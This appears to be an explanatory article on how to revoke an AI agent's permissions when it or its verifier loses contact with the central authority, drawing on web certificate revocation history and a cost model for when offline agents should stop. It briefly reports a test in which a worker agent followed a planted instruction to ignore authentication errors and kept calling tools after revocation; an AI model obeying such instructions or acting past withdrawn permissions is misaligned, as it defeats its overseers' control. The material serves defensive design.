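# Revoking an AI agent's permissions when it is cut off from central authority

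## What is being revoked, and which connection has been lost?

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that takes actions such as opening files, sending messages, calling other programs or operating a machine. NIST (2026), the United States standards agency, describes AI agents as "software systems that use data and algorithms to autonomously perform tasks". Each action needs a permission that somebody granted and may later want to withdraw. The job may have finished early, the agent may have started to misbehave, someone may have stolen the device it runs on, or the company may have changed its rules. Withdrawing a permission is routine while all the machines involved share a working network, but it gets hard if the agent, or the equipment it operates, cannot be reached when the decision is made.

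The *authority* is the person or system entitled to grant, change and withdraw an agent's permissions. In a company, this might be an administrator and the server that records the administrator's decisions. The *verifier* is the service or device that decides whether to honour an agent's request, such as a database, a payment service or an electronic lock. Authority and verifier are often different machines in different places, so the agent carries a *credential*, a piece of data such as a signed token or certificate that proves its permissions. The signature shows that the authority issued the credential and that nobody has altered it since, and the verifier can check this without contacting the authority. The check shows only what the authority granted in the past. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) treats every token as a cached copy of a permission as it stood on the day of issue,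 and this copy stays the same when the authority changes the permission.

A *policy* is the set of rules that the software around a model applies to what the agent may do. For example, a policy might let the agent read a certain folder but not delete anything in it.

*Revocation* means withdrawing a permission before it would have ended by itself, as when a manager cancels on Tuesday a pass that was due to expire on Friday. The *exposure window* is the span between the decision to revoke and the last use that a verifier accepts. It can be measured in time or in actions, and for software the number of actions can be surprisingly large. Parakhin calculates that number by multiplying the agent's speed by the remaining life of its credential. In sixty seconds, a person who clicks once a second makes about 60 requests, while an agent that makes 100 calls a second makes 6,000.

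An exposure window can occur without a network failure. In *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, Deochake (2026) gave a small group of agents access tokens valid for one hour, as is usual under the OAuth 2.0 standard, and then killed the agent that coordinated them. Its five workers made another 175 tool calls in the next 44.7 seconds, and their tokens still had 3,555 seconds left. Tokens of this kind do not require the verifier to check again whether an agent is still authorized.

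When a verifier asks whether a permission is still valid and gets no answer, it can *fail open*, which means continuing to honour the permission, or *fail closed*, which means refusing it. Web browsers mostly failed open when checking website certificates, a practice called "soft-fail". *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes a prototype gatekeeper for agents that fails closed at its higher security levels. If the gatekeeper cannot reach the service that holds the revocation record, it assumes that a revocation has happened and rejects the request. Otherwise an attacker could cut the gatekeeper off from that service and keep using old certificates.

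### A maintenance agent

In a hypothetical case, a maintenance agent's model runs on a technician's tablet, so the agent can work without a network. At remote sites, the tablet can be out of contact for up to 8 hours. The agent takes one action every 30 seconds during that time, so it can take up to 960 actions before the tablet reconnects.

The agent has three permissions. It may read equipment records, and the tablet holds a copy of them. It may write work orders, which the tablet stores and sends to the company's server once contact returns. It may also operate an electrical switch through a controller at the site. The controller has no outside connection either, but the tablet can reach it over short-range radio. The company's operations desk is the authority for all three permissions, but each has a different verifier. The tablet's software checks access to the records, the company's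 server accepts or rejects the work orders, and the controller accepts or rejects commands to operate the switch.

### Three places to withdraw a permission

The verifier is the firmest place to revoke a permission. If the controller refuses a command, the switch stays where it is, whatever the model generated and even if someone has tampered with the tablet. The verifier's owner has this control, and may not be the agent's operator. The switch might belong to a customer, for example, just as a bank runs its own payment service. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) describes a system that checks a stop switch at every authorisation, so a withdrawal takes effect at the agent's next action, well before the credential expires. Because this check is part of every request, it must add little overhead, and the stop switch must be reachable.

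The second place is the software that runs the agent. The model only proposes actions, and an ordinary program carries them out or declines to. This program holds the policy, and it is controlled by the operator and anyone else who controls the machine. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, this program enforces the permission rules, not the model. If a user removes a permission during a task, the change takes effect at the next tool call. In earlier versions it took effect only after the model had finished its turn, so even a revocation typed on the same computer had an exposure window. Revoking a permission here doesn't require a network, which is valuable for a device that is often offline.

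It has two weaknesses. A rule against a command matches the command as the model normally writes it, and the documentation warns that the same program can get past the rule if it is called in another form. More fundamentally, somebody who takes over the device can alter the software, or copy the credential and use it from a different program, and the verifier will still accept the credential.

The last part is the model, which its developer shapes by training and the operator and user shape by instructions. The operations desk could send the maintenance agent a message that it may no longer touch the switch, or the developer could ship a new version trained to refuse. Either would make an attempt less likely but would not block one. Deochake gave a worker agent a planted instruction to ignore all authentication errors and keep calling its tools. With only guardrails, which are filters inside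 the agent's own software, the worker made 20 successful calls after revocation. When a verifier required fresh proof of authorisation for each call, the same worker got ten refusals and no successes. The model followed the planted instruction both times, so the refusals came from the verifier. The test covered one attack on one small model, GPT-4o-mini, so it doesn't give a failure rate.

A developer that hosts the model on its own servers can take the blunter step of no longer answering the agent's requests. It loses this option when the model runs on other people's machines, as on the tablet.

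### Which connection is down

"Offline" can mean a lost connection from authority to verifier, from authority to agent, or from agent to verifier. These situations have little in common, so the table shows what a new revocation can still achieve in each.

| Connection lost | At the verifier | In the agent's software | In the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority to verifier | Only expiry dates and older revocations that the verifier already holds | New rules arrive and apply | New instructions arrive, without force |
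| Authority to agent | Takes effect at the next request | The last policy received stays in place | The old instructions and old version stay in place |
| Agent to verifier | No new request arrives to refuse | New rules arrive and apply | New instructions arrive, without force |
| Authority to both, while agent and verifier remain in touch | Only what the verifier already holds | Only what the device already holds | The old instructions and old version stay in place |
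| All three | No new request arrives to refuse | Only what the device already holds | The old instructions and old version stay in place |

The case in the first row is easy to miss because the authority may see nothing wrong. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) created this case deliberately in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*. Their identity server sent each revocation to two relays, each serving four gateways, which acted as the verifiers. A firewall rule stopped one relay from passing the message on, but that relay still acknowledged and stored the revocation. Of 225 calls made afterwards, 112 took effect, writing real files and database rows. The result was the same in all 30 rounds and in a second full run on separate machines.

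The proportion does not show how often this happens in practice, because the experimenters assigned exactly 112 calls to the four stranded gateways. The important result is that all 112 succeeded while the sender held a receipt. The experimenters then let an unmodified agent choose its own next steps. When the revocation was in force at the gateways, they refused all 31 of the agent's later calls. When some gateways were stranded, 344 calls went through, and 145 of those changed something.

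In that situation, the authority can still bypass the verifier and tell the agent's software to stop. This works for an honest agent on an honest device, but not against a thief.

When the authority has lost contact with the agent but can still reach the verifier, the verifier refuses the agent's next request, and the state of the agent's device hardly matters. This doesn't stop actions that pass through no outside verifier. An agent that edits files on a laptop is restricted only by the policy on that laptop, which may have some *staleness*, meaning how far a local copy lags behind the authority's current version. According to Anthropic's *Server-managed settings* page, an organisation's owners set the policy for Claude Code centrally, and each copy of the program fetches it at startup and then once an hour. If the fetch fails, the program normally continues with the last policy it received,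 but an organisation can choose to prevent it from starting without a fresh copy. Even on a healthy network, a running session can be up to an hour behind.

When the connection between agent and verifier is lost, new requests can't reach the verifier, but requests it accepted earlier can still take effect. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a controller that cancels a task, revokes its token and sees the local process exit. All three observations are accurate, but they don't cover a remote queue, where a message already waiting goes on to produce its effect.

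An agent that has lost every outside connection can do only what its own device allows. It can run its model, read from and write to storage, and drive any hardware attached to the device. The maintenance agent in a steel-walled basement can still go through 8 hours' worth of equipment records, but it cannot move the switch because it is out of radio range of the controller.

The dangerous arrangement is the fourth row, where the agent and verifier can reach each other but not the central authority. Home door locks have had this problem for years. *Smart Locks* (Ho, Leung and colleagues, 2016) examined five commercial models, four of which had no internet connection of their own and received all updates through the user's phone. To cancel a guest's access to one of them, the Danalock, the manufacturer's server sent a message to the guest's phone, which was supposed to pass it to the lock.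 A guest who switched the phone to airplane mode kept access, even though the owner's app showed that it had been revoked. The fifth model, Lockitron, had its own Wi-Fi connection and sent every request through the manufacturer's servers. Guests could not keep access by using airplane mode, but a server outage could lock out the residents.

The tablet corresponds to that phone, and the switch controller to the lock. Restoring the connection does not always solve the problem. *Perils and Mitigation of Security Risks of Cooperation in Mobile-as-a-Gateway IoT* (Zhou, Guan and colleagues, 2022) examined ten later devices of this type, all of which let in at least some users while offline. It found serious flaws in every one, including some that let a temporary guest keep access permanently, even after the device had received the revocation. Those flaws were design mistakes that better design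 can fix, but the airplane-mode problem is only partly a design mistake.

### What silence can mean

Suppose the tablet's last contact with the operations desk is at 08:00. In the first case, the desk revokes nothing, and a radio mast fails at 08:01. In the second, the desk revokes the switch permission at 08:01, but the mast fails before the message gets out. In the third, the mast works and the desk sends the revocation, but someone jams the signal. The tablet and the controller receive nothing in all three cases. Any rule they follow can depend only on what they have received and on their own clocks, so a rule that lets the agent work until noon in the first case also does so in the other two.

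Let T be the longest time an agent may work after its last contact with the central authority. A revocation issued just after that contact can go unenforced for up to T. Anyone who wants to guarantee that no agent works for more than T after being revoked must also stop every unrevoked agent after T without contact.

Cryptography does not solve this problem, because a signature proves who sent a message that arrived but gives no information about one that did not. Waiting longer produces only more silence, and randomizing the rule changes the odds equally on all three mornings. A designer can still choose T and enforce it well. One way to make T short is to use credentials that depend on a *heartbeat*, a signed and dated message that the authority's side sends at intervals. This does not remove the ambiguity, since, as Deochake notes, a parent agent that cannot deliver its heartbeats looks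 the same to the verifier as a revoked one. A jammer also keeps some influence under a strict rule. *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (2026), a design in which agents halt when they have been out of contact for a set period, concedes that whoever can keep the network down can keep the agents halted.

The authority also receives no messages from the disconnected agent. Parakhin points out that if the authority requires confirmation from every holder of a credential before it treats a revocation as complete, one offline agent is enough to make the process hang or fail open. Zhu and Wang's protocol reports "indeterminate" when evidence is missing, and never changes that to a success just because time has passed. A remote system that offers no status query, no barrier against late effects, no expiry and no final receipt can never count as stopped. Of those four, only an expiry fixed in advance works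 without any message after the connection is lost.

Computer scientists know a general form of this limit as the CAP theorem, after consistency, availability and partition tolerance. Eric Brewer proposed it in 2000. *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem* (Gilbert and Lynch, 2012) gives a version of the theorem in which no service on a network that can lose messages can both behave like a single up-to-date record and guarantee a response to every request. The proof follows the same pattern as the three mornings. A client asks one server for a value that another server, across a broken link, may have changed. The first server cannot tell whether it has changed, however long it waits, so it either answers and risks being wrong or never answers. For permissions, the change is the revocation and the client's question is whether the agent may still act.

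The theorem doesn't quite fit here, because a verifier that fails closed still returns an answer, which is wrong whenever the permission still stands. But designers of access controls count a wrongful refusal as lost availability, since it blocks legitimate work without letting a revoked agent act. Ho and colleagues apply the theorem to door locks this way.

Two of the compromises that Gilbert and Lynch describe apply directly here. A system can tolerate data up to a certain age, such as an hour, which amounts to choosing T. It can also make different choices for different operations.

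If T is 8 hours, the maintenance agent never stops for lack of contact, and a revocation issued just after the tablet drops off the network can fail to stop up to 960 actions. If the desk revokes permission an hour into the absence, that figure falls to 840. If T is one hour, the worst case is 120 actions, but the agent stands idle for seven hours of every full-length absence, including the great majority in which nobody has revoked anything.

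The second choice makes this less serious, because the three permissions carry different risks. The company's server can reject a work order when the tablet uploads it, so hundreds of orders written under a revoked permission may have no effect, provided that nobody has acted on them at the site. The server will have trouble telling these from orders written before the revocation, since the only evidence of when the agent wrote each one is the tablet's own clock. The agent can keep reading records for as long as the tablet's policy allows, but only those already on the tablet. The controller, however, acts on a switch command within moments, relying on a credential issued before the tablet left, and a refusal that arrives hours later will not undo what the switch did.

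## Why did revoking web certificates fail, and what replaced it?

Web browsers have faced a version of this problem on a large scale, because they check credentials from organisations they cannot always reach. Researchers have measured how well revocation works across millions of websites. For a long time it worked badly, and the main browsers have largely given up the original methods.

When a browser opens a secure page, the site's server sends it a certificate, a signed statement that a certain public key belongs to a certain domain name. The server uses the matching private key to prove that the certificate is its own. A *certificate authority*, an organisation that browser makers trust to issue certificates, checks that the applicant controls the domain and then signs the certificate, which also carries a serial number, a start date and an end date. Here, the certificate authority is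 the authority, the browser is the verifier and the certificate is the credential. The browser can check the signature and the dates on its own.

Anyone who steals a site's private key can pose as the site until the certificate expires, and before March 2026 a certificate could last 398 days. A stolen key is of little use by itself because the victim's browser will still connect to the real server, so the thief must also intercept the traffic between them. Much of the argument about revocation depends on where the thief intercepts it.

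### Lists and status checks

The older way to revoke a certificate is the *certificate revocation list*, or CRL. The certificate authority regularly publishes a signed file listing the serial numbers of unexpired certificates it has revoked. *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026), an article from APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, describes how a browser checks the list. The browser reads the list's web address from the certificate, downloads the list, verifies its signature, confirms that it is current, and looks for the certificate's serial number. If the number isn't there, that shows only that the certificate had not been revoked when the authority compiled the list.

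Each revocation list includes the date when the next one is due, and a browser may keep using its copy until then. Let's Encrypt, the largest certificate authority, published a list on 22 April 2026 that was valid until 1 May. A browser that downloaded it on the first day could miss a new revocation for nine days. The list had 1,562 entries, and the browser needed at most one of them.

*An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* (Liu, Tome and colleagues, 2015) measured 2,800 revocation lists, downloaded every day for six months. Half were smaller than 900 bytes, but these covered few certificates. The median certificate's list was 51 kilobytes. The largest list was 76 megabytes, all of which a browser would have to download before it could safely show the page.

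With the *Online Certificate Status Protocol* (OCSP), the browser checks a single certificate instead of fetching the list. It sends the certificate's serial number to the certificate authority's status server, called a responder, which returns a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". The answer is small, but it may be out of date because the browser can reuse it until it expires. In APNIC's example the answer was valid for seven days, so a browser that stored a "good" answer just before a revocation could rely on it for another week.

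OCSP also makes the browser wait for an answer, and it shows the certificate authority which internet address is visiting which site. The requests are unencrypted, so anyone along the route can recognise and block them.

### Who can block the check?

When a browser gets no answer to a status check, it can fail open or fail closed, which browser makers call *soft-fail* and *hard-fail*.

Adam Langley, who worked on Google's Chrome browser, tested how browsers handled failed revocation checks and reported the results in *Revocation doesn't work* (2011), on the blog ImperialViolet. Langley wrote a small proxy, a program that relays a browser's traffic, which let secure connections through and returned an error for everything else, including all revocation checks. Internet Explorer and Safari gave no sign of a problem. Firefox only removed the special marking it gave certificates with stricter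 identity checks. Chrome on Windows displayed a symbol that Langley suspected many people would ignore.

An attacker on the network can do what the proxy did. ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014) considers where such an attacker might be. Someone near the victim might run a fake Wi-Fi access point or work at the victim's internet provider. All the victim's traffic, including the status check, passes through the attacker, who drops the check, and the browser soft-fails. A government that wants to impersonate Facebook to its own citizens can do the same because it controls the cables into and out of the country.

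An attacker near the website can't block the victim's status check, which reaches the certificate authority by another route. Such an attacker might control the network around the server, or might have persuaded a domain registrar to point the site's name at a different machine. In 2011 Langley thought revocation would work in this case.

By 2014 Langley had two reasons to doubt that. First, the attacker can obtain a signed "good" answer before the owner revokes the certificate, and pass it to each visitor. That answer stays valid for days, and owners usually notice and reverse a domain hijacking sooner than that. Second, the attacker may not need the stolen certificate. Certificate authorities check control of a domain by sending an email or looking for a special page on the site, so an attacker who controls the site can pass the check and get a new certificate. When the owner has that one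 revoked, the attacker can go to another certificate authority.

The argument against revocation checking is very hard to answer when the attacker is near the user, because the browser cannot distinguish a blocked check from a broken network. The argument is weaker when the attacker is near the website, because it then depends on how certificate authorities happened to work. Their revocation answers lasted for days and a hijacker could pass their ownership checks, but both can change. Attackers are usually near the user, though, and against them a soft-fail check works only when nobody is attacking. An earlier post, ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), compared the soft-fail check to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash".

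Hard-fail would defeat an attacker who blocks the check, but Langley opposed it for several reasons. Some requests fail because the internet is unreliable. Hotel Wi-Fi often has a *captive portal*, a login page that guests must complete before they can use the network. That page often needs a certificate, but the network blocks the responder that could confirm the certificate is still valid, so a strict browser would never get online. An outage at one certificate authority would take down the sites that use its certificates, and criminals could take down many sites at once by flooding a responder with traffic.

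Liu and colleagues still preferred hard-fail. They argued that it would inform users of a real risk and might push certificate authorities to run more reliable services. They added that browsers can store a responder's answers and delivery networks can distribute copies, so the responder doesn't have to be a single point of failure.

A later measurement gave some support to both sides. Chung, Lok and colleagues (2018), in *Is the Web Ready for OCSP Must-Staple?*, queried 536 responders about 14,634 certificates every hour for more than four months, from six places around the world. They saw at least one outage at 36.8% of the responders. During a failure at the certificate authority Comodo, computers in Oregon, Sydney and Seoul could not get certificate status for about 163,000 popular domains for two hours. Hard-failing browsers without stored answers would have refused all those sites.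 However, the median answer was valid for a week, so anyone who had stored a recent one could have kept using it during the outage.

Langley made an exception for signed programs, where a check is worth making even if it soft-fails. Software makers sign their programs so that a computer can check where they came from. Someone with a stolen signing key can email a harmful program to a victim without controlling the victim's network, so the computer's status check goes through and returns "revoked". To block the check, the attacker would also have to intercept the victim's traffic, which is much harder than sending an email.

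### Letting the website bring the proof

*Stapling* moves the status check from the browser to the website. The server periodically requests its certificate's status from the responder, stores the signed response, and sends it to each visitor with the certificate. The browser doesn't have to make a separate request, so the certificate authority doesn't learn who is visiting. But a thief who uses a revoked certificate can leave out the response, and a browser that soft-fails will still accept the certificate.

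*Must-Staple*, which became a standard in 2015, is a marker in the certificate that requires the browser to refuse the certificate unless a current status answer comes with it. A thief can't remove the marker without invalidating the certificate's signature. After a revocation, the thief can use the last "good" answer until it expires, typically within a week, but can't get another one, and blocking the network doesn't help. Langley noted that the effect is much the same as making the certificate itself valid for only a few days.

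In April 2018, Chung and colleagues found the Must-Staple marker in only 29,709 of 112.8 million valid certificates, or about one in 3,800. They then set up a site with a Must-Staple certificate, turned stapling off, and visited it with 16 combinations of browser and operating system. Only four refused the certificate, all of them versions of Firefox. The other 12 accepted it without contacting the responder themselves.

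The server software had problems too. When Apache, a popular web server, could not reach the responder, it discarded even a still-valid answer. At other times it served expired answers. Nginx, another web server, kept a valid answer through an outage but sent none to the first visitor. An owner who turned on Must-Staple therefore risked making the site unreachable for a protection that most browsers ignored.

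Aas (2024), in *Ending OCSP Support in 2025*, gave both problems as reasons why Let's Encrypt would drop the feature. From May 2025, Let's Encrypt refused all requests for certificates with the Must-Staple marker. It had issued 97% of the Must-Staple certificates that Chung and colleagues found, so its refusal ended most of the Must-Staple experiment.

### Owners and issuers who did not revoke

These methods only help once somebody decides to revoke a certificate, and often nobody does. In April 2014 the public learned of Heartbleed, a bug in OpenSSL, the encryption software on many web servers. An attacker could send a malformed message and receive up to 64 kilobytes of the server's memory, which might include the private key. By one estimate, up to 17% of secure web servers were vulnerable. OpenSSL kept no record of these attacks, so administrators of vulnerable servers had to assume that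 someone had the key. They needed to repair the software, get a certificate for a new key and revoke the old certificate.

Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues (2014), in *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*, treated this as a natural experiment. They collected 628,692 valid certificates from the million most popular domains, identified servers that had run the faulty software, and tracked what the owners did. Three weeks after the announcement, owners had replaced only 27% of the vulnerable certificates and revoked only 13%. They left most of the replaced certificates unrevoked, so a thief could go on using them. Revocations also dropped sharply at weekends, even just after the announcement, which suggests that the process depended on people being at work. More than 95% of the certificate authorities' revocation lists were less than a day old, so the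 lists were not the bottleneck.

The revocations that owners did request reached few browsers. Liu and colleagues found that over 8% of unexpired certificates were revoked in early 2015, mostly because of Heartbleed. They ran 244 tests on 30 combinations of browser and operating system, varying the kind of certificate and the fault in the status service. No mobile browser checked for revocation. Every desktop browser except Internet Explorer accepted a website's own certificate when its revocation status was unavailable.

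The CA/Browser Forum, in which certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, sometimes requires authorities to revoke a certificate within 24 hours, even if its owner hasn't asked. Every site should therefore be able to install a new certificate within a day. The Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) acknowledges that many sites are not set up to do this. It adds that even when it is clear which certificates authorities must revoke and by when, revocation "does not consistently occur as expected".

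In July 2024 DigiCert, another large certificate authority, faced the 24-hour deadline because of a fault in how it checked who controlled a domain. It gave some customers several more days because they could not replace their certificates in time. Let's Encrypt had a similar problem in 2020. According to *Revocation Statuses on the Internet* (2021), it announced that it would revoke more than 3 million certificates because of a software bug, but revoked only 1.7 million.

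An issuer in this position can reach the network and has full power to revoke. But revoking on time would break paying customers' sites that day, while leaving a faulty certificate in place will probably harm nobody. The 24-hour rule is realistic only if customers can replace certificates automatically.

### Sending the list in advance

Google turned off OCSP checks in Chrome for most certificates because they were slow and had little apparent security benefit. According to Langley, a successful check in 2012 took about 300 milliseconds at the median and almost a second on average. Google now collects the certificate authorities' lists of revoked certificates, selects some of the entries, and sends this selection, called a *CRLSet*, to every copy of Chrome through the browser's update system.

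A CRLSet is harder to defeat than an online check because an attacker has to block every update from the moment of revocation, rather than one request during the attack. A fake access point in a café can't block an update that a laptop already received at home that morning. A government might be able to block every update for people who never leave its networks.

CRLSets are small because they omit almost all revocations. Google had hoped certificate authorities would separate urgent revocations from administrative ones, such as routine certificate changes, but they mostly didn't. In 2015, Liu and colleagues found that the CRLSet contained only 0.35% of all revocations. Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025) put the share at about 1%, or 35,000 of 4 million. The Chromium Projects' *CRLSets* describes CRLSets as mainly a way to block certificates quickly in emergencies, and says Google does not publish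 how it generates the sets.

Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, found a way to send browsers the entire set of revoked certificates. Its system, CRLite, uses the Certificate Transparency logs, which are public records of the certificates that authorities issue. Mozilla can compile both the revoked certificates and the valid ones from these logs. It compresses the revoked ones into a filter, a compact table that matches every member of a set but also accidentally matches some items outside it. Because Mozilla knows which valid certificates exist, it can find these accidental matches in advance and correct them with a second filter. Firefox checks each certificate against this data on the user's machine, so the check doesn't reveal which site the user is visiting.

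Firefox fetches an update every 12 hours and downloads about 300 kilobytes a day on average, half the size of a CRLSet. Downloading all the original lists every day would take 300 megabytes. Mozilla considers it essential to cover all revocations because about half have no stated reason, and some of those probably involve a security problem. Desktop versions of Firefox have used CRLite since version 137, and Mozilla has since been bringing it to Android. During the rollout, the median time to set up a secure connection fell from 56 to 40 milliseconds.

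The web went back to lists of revoked certificates. heise online's *Schedule published* reported that the CA/Browser Forum had already made these lists compulsory and OCSP optional. Let's Encrypt shut down its OCSP responders on 6 August 2025. In *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, Aas (2025) gave privacy as the main reason, since a court or government could compel a certificate authority to record who visited which site. The service also took considerable resources to run, handling about 340 billion requests a month at its peak. Other software had come to depend on such services, and Google Trust Services postponed the end of its own support to 1 May 2026 because some customers needed more time (*October 2025*, 2025).

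### Letting certificates run out

The other replacement is to make revocation less necessary. In 2011 Langley proposed certificates valid for only a few days. Servers would download new ones automatically, and to revoke a certificate the authority would "just stop renewing it". The browser would need only a clock, so an attacker who blocked messages would gain nothing. A six-hour outage at the certificate authority would do no harm, because each server would already hold a certificate good for several more days. Topalovic and colleagues made a similar proposal in 2012. Chung and colleagues describe it as a way to shrink the revocation data, since short-lived certificates might expire before anyone needs to revoke them.

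The industry took more than a decade to move in this direction. In April 2025 the members of the CA/Browser Forum voted to cut the maximum certificate lifetime in stages from 398 days to 47. Certificate authorities voted 25 to 0 in favour, with five abstaining, and Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla all voted for it. The ballot argued that certificate status services are unreliable, whereas browsers enforce expiry dates very reliably.

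DigiCert publishes the intermediate limits for the whole industry, and Let's Encrypt's *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days* gives its own somewhat faster timetable.

| For certificates issued from | Industry maximum | Let's Encrypt default |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 90 days |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 90 days |
| 10 February 2027 | 200 days | 64 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 64 days |
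| 16 February 2028 | 100 days | 45 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 45 days |

Certificates close to what Langley had in mind now exist. McPherrin's *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* (2026) announced that any Let's Encrypt user could request one valid for 160 hours, a little over six days. Users have to opt in, and Let's Encrypt had no plan to make these certificates the default. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* reported that the vast majority of its certificates still lasted 90 days in July 2026. As of December 2026, a new certificate may last up to 200 days, and Chrome users are protected from most revoked certificates only once those certificates expire.

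APNIC doubts that the shorter limits will achieve much, because attackers exploit a stolen key within minutes, which makes a 45-day limit hardly better than a 90-day one. This is a fair criticism if the aim is to stop a quick attack, but shorter limits also help when owners fail to revoke their certificates. Three weeks after Heartbleed, owners had still not revoked 87% of the vulnerable certificates, and an expiry date applies to those too. Frequent renewal also forces owners to automate it, which makes it much easier to replace a certificate within 24 hours.

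### What carries over to agents

A browser checks a stranger's certificate on behalf of a user who wants to know if it has been revoked, so only an outsider has a reason to block the revocation notice. With an agent, the device that presents the credential may also carry the message revoking it, like the guest's phone in the door-lock study or the maintenance agent's tablet. Someone who steals the tablet can do everything Langley's nearby attacker can, without having to set up a fake access point.

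This removes most of the advantage of a list sent in advance. Cutting off a browser for days takes a powerful attacker, but a thief can do the same to the tablet by switching on airplane mode. A device can also miss updates without an attacker. *Certificate Revocation in Microsoft Edge* (2022) gives the example of a computer that never connects to the internet. Its CRLSet changes only when somebody installs a new version of the browser.

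An online check is still worthwhile when an attacker can't block it, as in Langley's exception for signed programs. Someone who emails a harmful program can't interfere with the recipient's connection. Similarly, the company's server, which accepts or rejects the maintenance agent's work orders, has its own connection to the operations desk, and a thief with the tablet can't interfere with it. Even if the server accepted work orders when it couldn't reach the desk, the thief would have to wait for an outage or cause one. The value of an online check therefore depends on who can cut the verifier's connection to the authority, which may differ between permissions held by the same agent.

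Must-Staple is the closest model for a verifier without its own connection. The controller could refuse any switch command without a recent signed statement from the operations desk that the permission was still valid. The tablet would collect this statement before going out of range. A thief who blocked the network would get no further statements, and the last one would soon expire. An honest agent that stayed out of range too long would also lose the permission.

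Must-Staple failed on the web largely because certificate authorities, browser makers, server programmers and site owners all had to act. A company that runs both its agents and its verifiers can change them together, unless a customer owns the switch. The programming mistakes would be easy to repeat, so the tablet should fetch each statement well before the old one expires and, unlike Apache, keep the old one if the fetch fails. The system should also tolerate small clock errors. Chung and colleagues found that 17% of responders gave their answers a start time with no margin, so a browser whose clock was slightly slow would reject a valid answer.

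They also compared certificate authorities' published revocation lists with their responders' databases. At five authorities, the responder returned "good" for at least one certificate on the authority's own revocation list. Two of the five said this happened because they kept separate databases for the two services. If a company withdraws an agent's permission in the tablet's policy, on its server and at a controller, the three could disagree in the same way unless they all use one record.

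The size of the revocation list hindered browsers for years, but it is hardly a problem for agents, because a switch controller needs entries only for the few agents that may operate it. At the average of 38 bytes per entry that Liu and colleagues measured, a list of 100 revoked credentials would take less than 4 kilobytes. Privacy also matters less within one company, because the operations desk is supposed to know what its agents are doing. It matters more when the verifier belongs to somebody else. If a customer's controller checked with the desk before every command, the desk would learn when the customer's equipment was in use.

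Short lifetimes protect less when an agent's device is stolen than when a website's key is stolen. Someone who steals a website's key must also prove control of the domain to get a new certificate. A stolen tablet may contain everything it needs to renew its credential, so expiry stops the thief only if the operations desk learns of the theft and refuses the renewal.

Replacing credentials in bulk is also harder with agents. A web server is normally online, so automation can give it a new certificate within hours. If the company discovers that someone has copied the key it uses to sign its agents' credentials, it has to revoke all of them, and an honest agent in a basement can't receive a new credential until it is back in range. The company will then face the same pressure to delay as DigiCert did. It can estimate the disruption beforehand by counting how many of its agents, on an ordinary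 day, are out of contact for longer than its revocation deadline.

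## Should an agent that loses contact stop or carry on?

Before the tablet goes out of range, the operations desk has to choose T, the longest time an agent may work after its last contact, because it can't change T afterwards. The switch controller's owner has to make the same choice for the controller.

### The case for stopping

Ratify's *Revocation*, part of the documentation for an agent-credential protocol, bases permission on the authority still wanting the agent to have it. Under Ratify, a verifier trusts a credential only while it can confirm that the issuer "still wants this cert to be valid". Once it cannot confirm this, any further use of the credential relies on a guess about what the issuer wants.

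An agent's guess that its permissions still stand is most likely to be wrong during an attack, because the attacker can cause the loss of contact, as Langley argued about soft-fail in browsers. Carrying on can also do more harm than stopping. If a sound agent stops, a technician's job is delayed by a day, but if a compromised agent operates the wrong switch, somebody may be hurt, and restoring the connection won't undo that.

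Stopping also exposes faults, because people notice that the agents have stopped and repair the broken connection. If agents carry on, a broken revocation channel can go unnoticed until someone needs to revoke a permission.

### The case for carrying on

When an agent loses contact, the central authority rarely has good reason to revoke its permissions during the gap. Suppose such a reason arises for a given permission once in 10,000 hours. The chance of this happening during an eight-hour loss of contact is about 1 in 1,250, so a rule that stops the agent at once would stop it needlessly about 1,249 times for each time the stop was needed.

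A strict rule also lets one faulty or attacked service stop everything that depends on it, as Langley warned about hard-fail. Ratify's designers had a similar worry, so they left out any command to revoke everything one person has issued, because a mistake could stop 10,000 customers' agents.

Some work is also dangerous to interrupt. An agent that controls a pump or steers a vehicle can do damage by going quiet.

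The case for stopping is strong for the switch permission and weak for the permission to read equipment records. A simple calculation shows how large the difference can be.

### How long is it worth carrying on?

Let r be the rate of justified revocations, D the damage per hour from an agent that the desk should have revoked, and L the loss per hour from stopping a sound agent. After t hours of silence, the chance that the desk has revoked the permission is about rt. The expected damage from carrying on is therefore rtD per hour. It starts at zero and grows, while the loss from stopping stays at about L. Carrying on pays until the two are equal:

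t = L / (rD)

For the maintenance agent, let r be 1 in 10,000 hours and L be $200. If a compromised agent with access to the switch does $1,000,000 of damage an hour, the limit is 200 / (0.0001 × 1,000,000), or 2 hours. If a compromised agent that can read records does $5,000 of damage an hour, the limit is 400 hours. Both permissions have the same chance of revocation, so the limits differ only because of the damage.

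The approximation rt is slightly too high for long silences. The exact limit is ln(1 + L/D) / r, which gives 392 hours for the records and still 2 hours for the switch.

The same numbers give the average loss under each rule over an eight-hour absence. If the agent works for T hours and then stops, the expected damage is rDT²/2, and each remaining idle hour adds a loss of L.

| Rule for an eight-hour absence | Switch | Records |
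|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | $1,600 | $1,600 |
| Stop after 2 hours | $1,400 | $1,201 |
| Carry on throughout | $3,200 | $16 |

For the switch, the best rule saves only $200 compared with stopping at once, while carrying on throughout costs twice as much as stopping at once. A designer who is unsure what limit to set for the switch should therefore risk making it too short rather than much too long. For the records, however, stopping at once costs a hundred times as much as carrying on.

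The $3,200 is an average. Carrying on with the switch does no damage in 1,249 of 1,250 absences and about $4 million of damage in the other, because the revocation comes halfway through the absence on average. A company that couldn't survive that loss should set a shorter limit than the formula gives.

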